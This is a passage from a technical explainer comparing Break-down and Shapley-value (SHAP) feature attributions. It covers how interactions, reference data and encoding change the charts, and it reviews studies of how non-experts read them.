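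Charts can vary with the reference data as well as with the sampled orders or subsets. To save time, software often replaces the reference data with a small sample or a few cluster centres. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared these choices over repeated runs with different random seeds. Cluster centres made the runs more alike, but in many configurations they moved the attributions further from those for the actual data distribution. An auditor who sees the same chart twice therefore cannot conclude that it is accurate.

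Retraining a model can also change its attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a lender that retrains its model 20 times with different seeds. SHAP can then show income as the top factor about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half. More computation per chart would not remove this variation, because each chart may be accurate for its own model.

### Both methods on one wine

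Staniak and Biecek compared the two methods on the Portuguese red wine from the previous section. They used a support vector machine, which can represent curved relationships and interactions. It predicted a quality of 5.03 against a baseline of 5.61, and the wine's actual score was 5. The table shows six of the 11 chemical properties.

| Feature | Shapley value | Break-down |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | −0.22 | −0.32 |
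| Sulphates | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Volatile acidity | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Citric acid | +0.13 | +0.14 |
| pH | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Fixed acidity | −0.04 | +0.02 |

Both methods give alcohol the longest bar and agree closely on citric acid and pH. But sulphates have the second-longest bar with Shapley values and only the fifth-longest with Break-down. Their two values differ by 0.12, about a fifth of the gap between baseline and prediction. Fixed acidity changes sign between the methods, though both of its values are small. The Shapley values are probably sampled, since Staniak and Biecek knew of exact methods only for linear models and tree ensembles. They give no margin of error, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

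In their discussion, Staniak and Biecek cite this table as evidence that the two methods give nearly identical results for linear models. That claim is correct, but the table cannot support it, because the methods disagree in it by more than sampling error, which would not happen with a linear model. The table is better evidence for their concession about more complex models, though one wine cannot show how often the methods disagree.

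### There is more than one Shapley value

Even without sampling error, a prediction has no single correct set of Shapley values, partly because the values depend on the reference data. In the earlier linear example, the applicant's debt of €30,000 gets +10 because past borrowers owe €10,000 on average. If the reference group owed €40,000 on average, the same debt would get −5. Break-down attributions would change in the same way.

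The result also depends on how the software fills in absent features, meaning those outside S. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) names the two approaches described earlier as by far the most popular. The marginal approach overwrites the absent features, while the conditional approach averages only over cases that share the applicant's values for S. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the conditional approach but offer the marginal calculation as an approximation that assumes independent features.

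A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model uses only debt and predicts a 40% risk for high debt and 10% for low debt. Half of all borrowers have high debt, so the baseline is 25%. Among borrowers with a late payment, 80% have high debt, so their average prediction is 34%. For an applicant with high debt and a late payment, the two approaches divide the 15 points differently:

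| Approach | Debt | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +15 | 0 |
| Conditional | +10.5 | +4.5 |

The conditional chart assigns a contribution to the late payment, even though the model does not use it, because the payment record carries information about debt. The null-player property still holds formally, since fixing the late payment changes the conditional average. But an auditor would be wrong to take the bar as proof that the model uses payment records. The marginal chart avoids this error but relies on the unrealistic rows mentioned earlier.

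*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) adds a baseline version, which replaces absent features with the values of one chosen reference case. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight definitions on five datasets, including real card payments from a fraud-detection system:

| Definition | What replaces the absent features |
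|---|---|
| Zero baseline | zeros |
| Mean baseline | the average of each feature |
| Uniform | random values from a set range, all equally likely |
| Marginal | values taken together from the same past case |
| Joint-marginal | values drawn separately for each feature, ignoring how features go together |
| Conditional | values from cases similar to the explained one in the features in S |
| Search counterfactual | values from an altered case that would receive a chosen target prediction |
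| Filtered conditional | values from past cases whose predictions fall in a chosen range |

The marginal and joint-marginal attributions largely agreed. The zero-baseline attributions differed from those that draw on the data, and the conditional version spread its amounts over more features. The filtered conditional version concentrated them on a few features but changed a lot when the case changed slightly. None of the definitions reliably made the people who used the charts more accurate.

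To make the comparison fair, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used the same kind of neural network to estimate the attributions for every definition, and they concluded that the observed differences came from the definitions. This is convincing for some of them. With the zero baseline, the network's top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run in 90% of cases. But the two matched in only 63% of cases for the conditional version and 53% for the search counterfactual, so estimation error may explain part of how these two definitions differ from the others.

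### How the data are encoded

A feature's attribution also depends on how the feature is represented. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts whether residents of Virginia earn more than $50,000. For one person, age had a SHAP weight of 0.99 and ranked first. They then divided ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each exact age with the median of its range. The model stayed the same, but the weight of age fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth. Elsewhere the paper gives the starting weight as −0.59, so the change in rank is more reliable than the change in weight.

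Such a chart explains a slightly different input, because the model receives a rounded age. Hwang and colleagues therefore checked how often the bars still added up to the originally predicted class. When they set the boundaries of the age ranges to make age look unimportant, this share was 88.6% with two ranges and about 95% with seven. In a model of public health insurance, putting White and Black residents into one category similarly brought the importance shown for race close to zero, while 98% of the explanations still matched the predicted class.

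In other experiments, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model after each change, and age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. This larger figure is weaker evidence against SHAP, since a retrained model may really use age differently. The experiments did not test Break-down, but it uses the same subset values and should be susceptible to the same changes.

Encoding can also split one fact into several bars. Many models represent a category as a group of yes-or-no columns, so a chart may have one bar for "smoker = yes" and another for "smoker = no". Hwang and colleagues add up the weights of a feature's columns to measure its total effect. An auditor who does not know about this encoding could count the same fact as two reasons, or overlook it because each of its bars is short.

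## How each method handles interactions between features

If Break-down and Shapley values use the same averages and the software computes both exactly, their charts can disagree only because of interactions. An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several features and the sum of their separate effects. In the loan example, debt and the late payment together add 24 points more than the sum of what each adds alone. A chart has only one bar per feature, and its bars must add up to the gap between baseline and prediction, so each method has to assign these points to individual features. Tan et al. (2018) compared Shapley values with three other kinds of additive explanation and found that each distributes interaction effects differently.

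### The last feature or equal shares

Every subset value is the baseline plus a number of effects that belong to particular sets of features. Write m(T) for the effect of set T. Then

v(S) = baseline + the sum of m(T) over all non-empty sets T contained in S

For one feature, m is its single-step effect. For a pair, m is what remains of the pair's joint change after subtracting both single-step effects. For three features, one subtracts the three single effects and the three pair effects, and so on. Game theorists call these amounts Harsanyi dividends, a term that Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022), in *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, define in this recursive way. The loan example has seven of them:

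| Set | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| D | 30 − 20 | +10 |
| L | 26 − 20 | +6 |
| J | 18 − 20 | −2 |
| D and L | 60 − 20 − 10 − 6 | +24 |
| D and J | 28 − 20 − 10 + 2 | 0 |
| L and J | 24 − 20 − 6 + 2 | 0 |
| D, L and J | 58 − 20 − 10 − 6 + 2 − 24 | 0 |

Break-down assigns each effect entirely to the feature in its set that comes last in the order, because the effect enters the average only once every feature in the set has the applicant's value. A feature's contribution is therefore the sum of the effects of all the sets it completes. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) contains the general formula. If debt comes first, it completes only its own set and gets 10. The late payment then completes two sets, its own and the pair, and gets 6 + 24 = 30.

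Shapley values divide each effect equally among the features in its set, because they average over all orders and each of those features comes last equally often. Debt therefore gets 10 + 12 = 22 and the late payment gets 6 + 12 = 18. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), this description of the Shapley value is more intuitive than the usual formulas.

When two features interact, the later feature's Break-down attribution is higher than its Shapley value by half the joint effect, and the earlier feature's is lower by the same amount. In the loan example, the difference is 12 points for each feature. If three features shared an effect of 24 points, Break-down would give all 24 to the last feature, while each feature's Shapley value would include 8.

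The same rule explains why one order and its reverse were enough to compute the loan's Shapley values exactly. Each feature in an interacting pair comes last in one of the two orders. These two orders are not enough for an interaction among three features, because the middle feature comes last in neither.

The two methods disagree most when features have an effect only in combination. Kroupa and colleagues mention the XOR model, in which the output is 1 if exactly one of two random bits is 1. Knowing one bit leaves the average output at 0.5, and knowing both determines the output. When the output is 1, Break-down gives 0 to the first bit considered and +0.5 to the second, although the two play identical roles. Each bit has a Shapley value of +0.25.

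Neither division follows from the model itself. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, show that each joint effect can be split using any non-negative weights that sum to one, and the bars will still add up to the prediction. They think the choice of averages matters more than the choice of split. Their example is the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with two correlated inputs. Under conditional averages, the Shapley value of x₁ includes terms in x₂², which does not appear in the model. With averages designed to separate the dependence between the inputs, x₁ gets its own value plus half the product.

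Splitting an interaction equally between features is at least neutral when nobody has a reason to prefer one order, but someone who has a reason may want to assign the whole interaction to one feature. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same choice in forecasting, where analysts explain why a new forecast differs from an old one. If they change the inputs one by one, each interaction is assigned to whichever input they change later.

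### The two-year-old boy in second class

In Gosiewska and Biecek's *Titanic* example, a random forest gives a boy a 0.964 probability of survival, against a baseline of about 0.41.

| Explanation | Age | Sex | Ticket class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-down, class before age | +0.81 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Break-down, age before class | +0.27 | −0.19 | +0.48 |
| SHAP | +0.41 | −0.09 | +0.24 |

The second Break-down chart attributes 0.546 less to age and 0.546 more to ticket class than the first, and the other attributions are the same. This 0.546 is the joint effect of age and class for a male passenger, because both charts fix sex first.

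The first chart attributes the prediction to the boy's age, so an auditor would ask whether small children had priority in the lifeboats. The second attributes it mainly to his second-class ticket, so the auditor would ask whether second-class passengers had better access to the boats. SHAP's chart shows age and class as two separate advantages. An auditor could easily infer from it that a second-class ticket helped male passengers in general, but the first Break-down chart shows that the model's average prediction for them falls when class is fixed at second. The model has learned that second class goes with survival for young boys, which none of the three charts shows.

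The textbook chapter *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)* shows, without using any model, that the interaction also exists in the passenger records. The survival rate was 20.5% for all male passengers, 13.5% for those in second class and 40.7% for boys up to 16. If the two groups' differences from the overall male rate simply added up, a boy in second class would have had a 33.7% chance of surviving. But 11 of the 12 boys in second class survived (91.7%), so the interaction amounts to 58 percentage points. (The chapter's text gives 57 because it misprints the survival rate as 90.7%.) Twelve boys are a small basis for any rule, and an auditor would have good reason to ask how many such cases the model's confidence is based on, which an attribution chart does not show.

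LIME and SHAP give opposite signs for all three features for this boy. Gosiewska and Biecek suspect interactions here too. The rule above doesn't apply to this difference, because LIME fits a separate linear model instead of dividing the same averages.

### The spread over random orders

Comparing two charts by hand works for three features but not for 12, so Gosiewska and Biecek's plot of contributions over random orders is more practical. For the boy, the plot uses 100 orders. On each feature's bar, a thin line marks the full range of its contributions and a thick line marks the interquartile range (the middle half). The software lesson *Step 8. Shapley values and the Break-down plots* includes an option that adds box plots to a SHAP chart.

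In the loan example, the ranges for debt (10 to 34) and the late payment (6 to 30) are both 24 points wide, because a feature receives either the whole joint effect or none of it.

Gosiewska and Biecek call this procedure bootstrapping, but bootstrapping normally means resampling the data to estimate how much a result would vary between samples, and here the data stay the same. They also write that the bars show the uncertainty of SHAP, which confuses the range of attributions across orders with the error in their average. Debt's attribution would still range from 10 to 34 after a million random orders, while the error in the average shrinks with more orders. With 100 random orders, the estimate of debt's Shapley value has a standard error of 1.2 points. Averaging all six possible orders gives the exact value.

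The spread in a feature's break-down contributions across orders is better understood as a sign of interaction than as uncertainty. It represents uncertainty only in that a reader with no reason to prefer one order cannot say which contribution is the feature's own. An additive model gives each feature the same contribution in every order, so it has no spread, but its prediction about a borrower can still be wrong.

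The spread of a feature's contributions across orders is an incomplete sign of interaction because it does not show which features interact with each other. Four features with wide ranges could be two separate pairs or one group of four. The algorithm also defines the spread as the interquartile range, which can miss interactions among larger sets of features. In a set of five, each feature comes last in only a fifth of the orders, so the middle half of its contributions may not vary at all, and only the thin line in the plot would show the effect.

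### iBreakDown and its joint bars

iBreakDown, the extension of Break-down that Gosiewska and Biecek propose, looks for the interacting pairs and can give a pair one joint bar. For the loan, it works as follows.

1. It computes the single-step effect of each feature: +10 for debt, +6 for the late payment and −2 for the job.
2. It fixes each pair of features together and subtracts the two single-step effects from the resulting change. Debt and the late payment raise the average by 40, which leaves 40 − 10 − 6 = 24. The other two pairs leave 0.
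3. It sorts single effects and pair effects in one list by absolute size: the pair of debt and late payment (24), debt (10), late payment (6), job (2), and the two pairs with 0.
4. It goes down the list and accepts an entry only if the chart does not yet contain any of its features. It accepts the pair, skips debt and the late payment because the pair has used them up, and accepts the job.
5. It computes Break-down contributions along this path. The averages are 20, 60 and 58, so the joint bar is +40 and the job's bar is −2.

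The chart now has two bars instead of three and no longer assigns the 24 points to a single feature. Putting the job first would not change either bar, so for this applicant the joint bar removes all dependence on order.

In the *Titanic* example, iBreakDown combines age and class into one bar of +53.5 percentage points. The bars must add up to about 55.6, which leaves roughly +2 for the boy's sex, compared with −19 in both earlier charts. The sign changes because sex now comes last, after the joint bar, so its bar includes its interactions with age and class. An auditor who knows that few men survived would find it rather odd to see a small advantage for being male.

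A chart without joint bars may also hide an interaction, because a pair gets a bar only if its interaction ranks above both of its features. If the joint effect of debt and the late payment were 8 points instead of 24, debt would rank first with 10 points, which would rule out a joint bar. The chart would show +10 for debt and +14 for the late payment, without showing that 8 of the 14 points depend on the debt. Each feature can enter only one pair, so if debt also interacted with the job, the weaker of the two interactions would stay hidden in a single feature's bar.

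The search for pairs needs p(p + 1)/2 averages for p features, or 78 for 12 features, as many as the step-up search. According to the chapter, the procedure doesn't test for statistical significance, so it may pick up accidental interactions in small datasets. Joint bars are also off by default, according to the iBreakDown manual, so a user has to ask for them.

### What a joint bar hides

The joint bar of +40 in the loan example is the sum of 10 for debt, 6 for the late payment and 24 for their interaction. A reader cannot recover these amounts from the chart. The bar would look the same if debt and the late payment contributed 20 each and did not interact, although iBreakDown would not have joined them in that case. Gosiewska and Biecek acknowledge this and would like to separate main effects from interactions in later versions. They also concede that joint bars may be harder to understand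 than single ones and call for studies with readers.

A joint bar can hide much more when the amounts it combines have opposite signs. The chapter's example is a prediction for an eight-year-old boy who travelled in first class on a fare of 72. First class alone raises the average prediction by 18.5 percentage points and the fare alone by 14.3, but together they raise it by only 9.8, so the interaction is about −23. The fare is high for the ship as a whole but below the median for first class, so the combination indicates one of the cheaper first-class tickets. In the chart, which places age first, the joint bar for fare and class is just +3.9. A reader would reasonably conclude that fare and class matter little to this prediction, although each alone moves the average far more.

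### SHAP interaction values

Lundberg and colleagues keep the separate amounts visible by replacing the list of attributions with a table. For features i and j, they compute the interaction

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

for every set S of the other features and take a weighted average. Half of it goes into the cell for i and j, and half into the cell for j and i. The diagonal contains each feature's main effect, defined as its Shapley value minus its interaction cells. In the loan example, the interaction is 24 whether or not the job is fixed:

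| | Debt | Late payment | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | +10 | +12 | 0 |
| Late payment | +12 | +6 | 0 |
| Job | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Each row adds up to the feature's Shapley value, and the whole table adds up to 38. The table contains all the information in both Break-down charts and the SHAP chart, and it also shows which pair of features makes them differ.

Main effects are harder to interpret when an interaction involves more than two features. Suppose three features have no effect alone or in pairs but together add 12 points. Each has a Shapley value of 4. The formula puts 3 points into each of the six interaction cells, so each main effect is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. To an auditor, each feature would appear to lower the prediction by itself, though none has any effect alone. Other indices avoid this. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) explains that the Shapley-Taylor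 index for pairs keeps interactions out of the individual effects and assigns all larger interactions to pairs. Here it would give 0 to each feature and 4 to each pair.

The table's size is the more practical obstacle. With twelve features, it lists 12 main effects and 66 pairwise interactions, or 78 numbers for one prediction. An analyst can search the table for patterns, but a loan officer with a queue of cases probably won't. Gosiewska and Biecek have a different objection, that averaging over all feature orders makes it hard to judge how stable the explanation is. This objection seems weak, because the table shows how much of each Shapley value comes from interactions.

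### Grouping features into parts

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, look for an explanation between 12 bars and 78 numbers. Their method, iSHAP, divides the features into groups and gives each group one amount. To score a division, it fixes each group separately and adds up the resulting changes from the baseline. The score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between this sum and the actual change, plus a penalty λ for every pair of features that share a group.

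| Division of the loan's features | Sum of changes | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| each feature alone | 14 | 576 | 0 |
| debt with late payment, job alone | 38 | 0 | λ |
| all three together | 38 | 0 | 3λ |

The middle row scores best for any positive λ below 576. To avoid trying every division, iSHAP first tests each pair of features for a statistically significant interaction over random sets of other features, and groups only features connected by such interactions. Groups can be any size. iSHAP then computes Shapley values with the groups as players. For the loan, this gives the same +40 and −2 as iBreakDown.

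The results differ when a group still interacts with the features outside it. If iSHAP also grouped age with class for the boy on the *Titanic*, it would average over both orders of that pair and sex. This would give about +64 for the pair and −8 for sex, so the odd advantage for being male would disappear. iSHAP also reports the interaction within a group as a separate number, so the loan chart would show 16 + 24 instead of 40, but it still does not divide the 16 between debt and the late payment.

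In one case from Xu and colleagues, a random forest correctly predicted that a 55-year-old COVID-19 patient with hypertension and diabetes would survive. SHAP gave hypertension +7.1 percentage points, as if high blood pressure had protected the patient. A physician who looks for features that push in the wrong direction would have reason to reject this correct prediction. Xu and colleagues attribute the positive sign to an interaction with age. Hypertension and diabetes generally lower the predicted chance of survival, but much less for this patient than for the mostly older people in the data. SHAP splits this difference among the features involved, and hypertension's share is larger than its own harmful effect. iSHAP puts age, hypertension and diabetes into one group with 10.2 + 18.6 points, so its chart has no separate positive bar for hypertension. A domain professional who sees only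 the SHAP chart cannot tell such a bar from a real fault in the model.

Listing every interaction is hardly a practical alternative, because there can be hundreds of them. For one prediction of bicycle rentals, Xu and colleagues also ran NSHAP, which assigns a value to every set of features, and got 751 non-zero values.

One test measured how well explanations describe a model by mixing the features of two cases, adding up the amounts that each explanation assigns to them, and comparing the sum with the model's prediction for the mixed case. On a credit dataset, iSHAP explained about 90% of the variance in the predictions, while SHAP, NSHAP and LIME explained 60 to 70%. The test imitates an experiment in which people predict a model's output, but a program did the adding. It shows that amounts assigned to groups of features carry more information about the model, but not whether a person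 could use that information or spot a wrong prediction with it.

### How often joint bars appear

To find out how common interactions are in practice, Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 28 two-class datasets from the public collection OpenML, each with fewer than 100 features. On each dataset they trained a random forest and three gradient boosting machines, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The trees had a maximum depth of one question in the first machine, two in the second and three in the third. The first machine is therefore additive, while the second can combine up to two features and the third up to three. Explaining 50 cases for each of the four models on each dataset gave 5,600 explanations.

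Their text reports that about 71% of these contain interactions. The paper's own tables, which list the number of explanations with no joint bar, one joint bar and so on, give a different total:

| Model | Explanations with at least one joint bar | Share of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting, depth 1 | 205 | 15% |
| Boosting, depth 2 | 466 | 33% |
| Boosting, depth 3 | 650 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 | 51% |

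In total, iBreakDown detected interactions in 2,036 of 5,600 explanations, or about 36%. Leaving out the additive models raises the share to 44%. The paper's conclusion that iBreakDown detected interactions in the majority of explanations holds only for random forests, where the share is barely above half. The published figure of 71% may come from a different count. Of the 112 combinations of dataset and model, 82 (73%) have a joint bar in at least one of their 50 explanations. This is close to the published figure but doesn't match it, so the figure's origin remains unclear.

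Neither percentage measures how often an ordinary chart would mislead someone. iBreakDown omits an interaction that is smaller than the individual effect of one of its features, even when the interaction is large enough to change the order of the bars. It also counts a joint bar of half a percentage point the same as one of 50 points.

Some of the results suggest that the method finds real interactions. On monks-problems-1, none of the 50 explanations has a joint bar for the additive model, and all 50 do for the other three models. On monks-problems-2, the number of explanations with a joint bar rises from 0 for depth 1 to 18 for depth 2 and 50 for depth 3, and the models' accuracy also improves markedly when they can use interactions. But the results can differ completely between two models of the same data. On MagicTelescope, boosting with depth 2 produces no joint bars, and with depth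 3 every explanation has at least four.

### Joint bars for additive models

Additive models have no interactions, so iBreakDown should produce no joint bars for them if it detects only interactions in the model, but it produced 205. Four datasets account for 192 of these: *spambase*, *electricity* and *bank-marketing* with 50 each, and *wdbc* with 42. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the joint bars to correlations in the data.

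Correlation can make two features appear to interact if the software uses conditional averages. If the features always occur together, fixing one reveals the other, so fixing both changes the average no more than fixing one. The paper's pseudocode for single and pair effects overwrites columns instead. In an additive model, overwriting two columns changes the average by exactly the sum of the two separate changes, however strongly the features correlate.

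An interaction can also come from the scale of the prediction. Two-class boosting usually sums its trees in log-odds, so, like logistic regression, it is not additive in probabilities. Suppose two rare features each add 4 to the log-odds, which are −6 without them. The probability is about 0.2% with neither feature, 12% with one and 88% with both. For a case with both, each feature's single-step effect is about 12 percentage points and their interaction is about 64, so iBreakDown would draw a joint bar even if no tree in the model combines two features.

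Changing the scale can also reorder SHAP's bars. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* gives the example of a model that simply adds two effects. On the log-odds scale, the attributions are −0.5 for feature A and −6.0 for feature B. On the probability scale, they are −0.11 for A and −0.03 for B.

Rerunning the benchmark in log-odds would test this explanation, because the joint bars of the additive models should vanish if the averages come from overwriting. But the tables already suggest that scale and correlation cannot account for all of these bars. On *spambase*, every explanation of the additive model has at least four joint bars, while the depth-2 model has none in 50 explanations. On *electricity*, the numbers are 50 and 2. The correlations are the same for both models, and presumably so is the scale. Features that the additive model never uses may be the cause.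 Their single effects are all zero, so a rounding error could be enough to place a pair of them higher in the list. Such joint bars would have almost no length, which could be checked by rerunning the published code.

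## How people without machine-learning training read these charts

Software can draw both Break-down and Shapley-value attributions as waterfall charts that look much alike, with a baseline, a prediction and one bar per feature. However, the order of the bars is part of the calculation in a Break-down chart, whereas in a SHAP chart the software sorts the bars by size after the calculation is finished.

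### Two waterfalls with the same labels

A SHAP waterfall starts at the bottom, according to Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*. The smallest contribution leaves the baseline, and the largest reaches the prediction at the top. A Break-down waterfall starts at the top with the feature that the method fixes first. For the loan applicant, both charts nevertheless list debt, late payment and job from top to bottom:

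| Feature | Break-down bar | SHAP bar |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | from 20 to 30 | from 36 to 58 |
| Late payment | from 30 to 60 | from 18 to 36 |
| Job | from 60 to 58 | from 20 to 18 |

In the Break-down chart, each point where two bars meet is a subset value, such as 60 for debt and late payment together. In the SHAP chart, these points are only running totals. Someone who reads the SHAP chart as a scenario, starting from the baseline, would conclude that the average risk is 36 when everyone has the applicant's job and late payment, but it is actually 24. The running total is 12 points higher because the bar for late payment includes half of its interaction with debt, even though debt has not been added yet.

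The opposite mistake is to read a Break-down chart as a ranking. Bars in a SHAP waterfall get shorter from top to bottom, so a reader could tell from a long bar below a shorter one that the chart is not a ranking by size, but only if they knew both kinds of chart. For an additive model, neither mistake is harmful, because the points where one bar ends and the next begins are real averages in both charts, and the bars keep their lengths in any order.

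SHAP's force plot avoids the scenario reading by placing all contributions on one horizontal line. Features that raise the prediction are in red to its left, those that lower it are in blue to its right, and the largest are closest to it. In the loan example, the late payment covers 18 to 36, debt covers 36 to 58 and the job covers 58 to 60. The baseline of 20 falls inside the late payment's section, so a reader cannot follow the sections from baseline to prediction. A plain bar chart starts every bar at zero and has no running totals, but it omits the baseline and the prediction unless the software prints them separately.

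The colours can also confuse readers. Red suits a feature that raises the risk of default, but Kaufman and colleagues' model recommended loans, so red marked features that helped the applicant. Some participants found this counter-intuitive.

### Which division people find natural

When Lundberg and colleagues asked people to divide credit between fever and cough, the most common answer was an equal split, which Shapley values also give. Participants could enter any numbers, so an equal split seems natural to many people when two causes play identical roles.

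This is weaker support for Shapley values than it appears, because other rules give the same answer in this case. One such rule divides a joint effect in proportion to each feature's effect alone. Fever and cough each add 20 points alone, so this rule also gives them 30 each. In the loan example, it divides the joint 24 points into 15 for debt and 9 for the late payment. Debt then gets 25 and the late payment 15, whereas their Shapley values are 22 and 18. Lundberg and colleagues also had a less symmetric model, in which cough has the larger effect, but they asked only about the symmetric one.

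The question was also about fair shares, which a Break-down chart is not meant to show. A person may think that fever and cough deserve equal credit and still understand that the average rose by 20 points with the first symptom and by 40 with the second.

### Reading the bars

Kaufman and colleagues tested how well people read six kinds of chart. Across all their surveys, they recruited 818 participants on Prolific, a website for paid studies. About three quarters had no knowledge of machine learning or called themselves beginners. In the main comparison, 438 participants each saw one kind of chart for seven loan scenarios. They judged whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power and which features pushed the model towards "yes" or "no".

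| Chart | Average comprehension score | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 45.8 |
| ELI5, a coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris paribus plots | 23.9 | 58.3 |
| Anchors, an if-then rule | 23.0 | 53.9 |

The researchers used the same feature order and the same SHAP contributions in all the charts. The comparison therefore tests the chart designs and does not test whether LIME's own numbers are easier to understand than SHAP's. SHAP's waterfall and force plots scored almost the same, which suggests that the choice between them matters little for questions this simple.

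Participants did badly with ceteris paribus plots partly because the questions required them to infer from the curves which feature contributed most. When the researchers added explicit contributions that appeared under the mouse pointer, comprehension rose by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

People trusted the model most with the ceteris paribus plots, which they understood second worst. The model favoured men, and participants who understood it better noticed more bias and, sensibly, trusted it less. But in a later experiment, a more complicated version of a chart slightly lowered perceived bias and slightly raised trust, even though the model was the same and comprehension hardly changed. Trust and liking are therefore poor evidence that a chart has informed its readers. Self-rated understanding was only slightly better evidence, with a correlation of 0.33 with actual scores.

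None of the comprehension questions covered whether the model's prediction was right, so a participant could answer all of them correctly even when the prediction about a borrower was wrong.

### What the length of a bar means

Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study could earn most of their points by comparing lengths and directions. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) also asked participants what the numbers mean. The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, read descriptions of invented patients, together with a cancer risk from QCancer, a prediction algorithm for doctors. The medical students fall between laypeople and domain professionals in expertise.

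Each participant saw SHAP charts for two patients and a simpler explanation, Occlusion-1, for two others. Occlusion-1 changes only one feature, setting it to the value of a healthy reference patient, and reports the difference in predicted risk. Half the participants saw these differences as a chart and half as sentences. Rago and colleagues showed SHAP only as a chart because they found no way to put its values into sentences that were both accurate and easy to follow.

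In Occlusion-1, as in Break-down, each amount is the difference between two predictions that someone could describe. In effect, Occlusion-1 treats every feature as the last one in the order. Applied to the averages of the loan example, it would give 34 to debt, 30 to the late payment and −2 to the job. These amounts add up to 62 instead of 38, because the interaction between debt and the late payment is counted in full in both of their amounts. In Rago and colleagues' own example, the six amounts for a 65-year-old smoker add up to more than 108 percentage points, although the predicted risk is 31.9%.

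Most people had no trouble finding the most important feature. Among the public, 72% named it correctly for at least three of the four patients, and 86% of the students did. Participants then had to choose which of four descriptions explained a feature's percentage. Rago and colleagues report the results as odds, which correspond to roughly these probabilities:

| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
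| Recognized the meaning of SHAP's percentages | 32% | 24% |
| Recognized the meaning of Occlusion-1's percentages | 24% | 39% |
| Self-rated understanding, SHAP chart (0–10) | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Self-rated understanding, Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Self-rated understanding, Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than the 25% expected from guessing, and even that was not significantly better than their result for SHAP in a direct comparison. Many people could therefore point to the longest bar without knowing what its length measured, although the chart had appeared with a description on the previous page.

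The test may have been too hard, as Rago and colleagues acknowledge. The correct description of SHAP referred vaguely to an importance based on different configurations of the other features. A wrong option described the percentage as the part of the predicted risk associated with the feature, which a teacher might well tell a beginner. The low scores show that people do not learn the definition from a short text, but they are weaker evidence that people misunderstand the chart in ways that would affect a decision.

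Both groups rated the Occlusion-1 text higher than the SHAP chart, but neither rated the Occlusion-1 chart significantly higher than the SHAP chart. They may therefore have preferred sentences to charts, with the attribution method making little difference. Settling this would require a text version of SHAP.

### Confidence before and after a test

People often think they understand a bicycle or a lock until they have to explain how it works. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for it in readers of SHAP values. The study had 40 participants from a university mailing list, supervised by a moderator, and 107 online workers, nearly all of whom had a degree. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

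The participants explored a table of 16 loan requests with predicted default risks. Red cells marked values that raised the risk above the baseline of 32%, blue cells marked values that lowered it, and stronger colours meant larger SHAP values. A tooltip gave the exact amount. Participants could load further requests and try out invented ones. They then wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7:

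| Stage | Moderated group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the eight questions, participants chose the range of a prediction from five options. In the other two, they chose which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The online group was less confident at the end than before seeing any explanation.

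Participants clearly overestimated what they had learned, but it is less clear how much SHAP contributed to this. No group took the test without having seen SHAP values, so the study cannot show whether the values helped. The online workers already rated their understanding above the middle of the scale after seeing only predictions. Their ratings hardly changed until they saw their test scores, and a poor score would probably lower anyone's rating, whatever explanation they had been shown. The test was also demanding because participants had to work out a model's general behaviour from individual cases, which an auditor reading one chart at a time may not need to do.

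Six participants thought aloud while they explored, and their mistakes are perhaps more informative than the ratings. All of them noticed that features interacted, but they often overestimated or underestimated how much. Some remembered a striking combination, such as self-employed people in rural areas, and missed that another feature mattered too. Others assumed that increasing a feature's value would always push the risk in the same direction, and they called the model illogical when it did not. The same assumption could lead an auditor to reject the correct prediction for the COVID-19 patient with hypertension.

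### Conclusions the chart does not support

People can also conclude too much from a chart that is easy to read. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 online workers in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Each participant saw four explanations of disease predictions and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation contained enough information to settle only one of its two statements, so the correct answer for the other was "impossible to infer".

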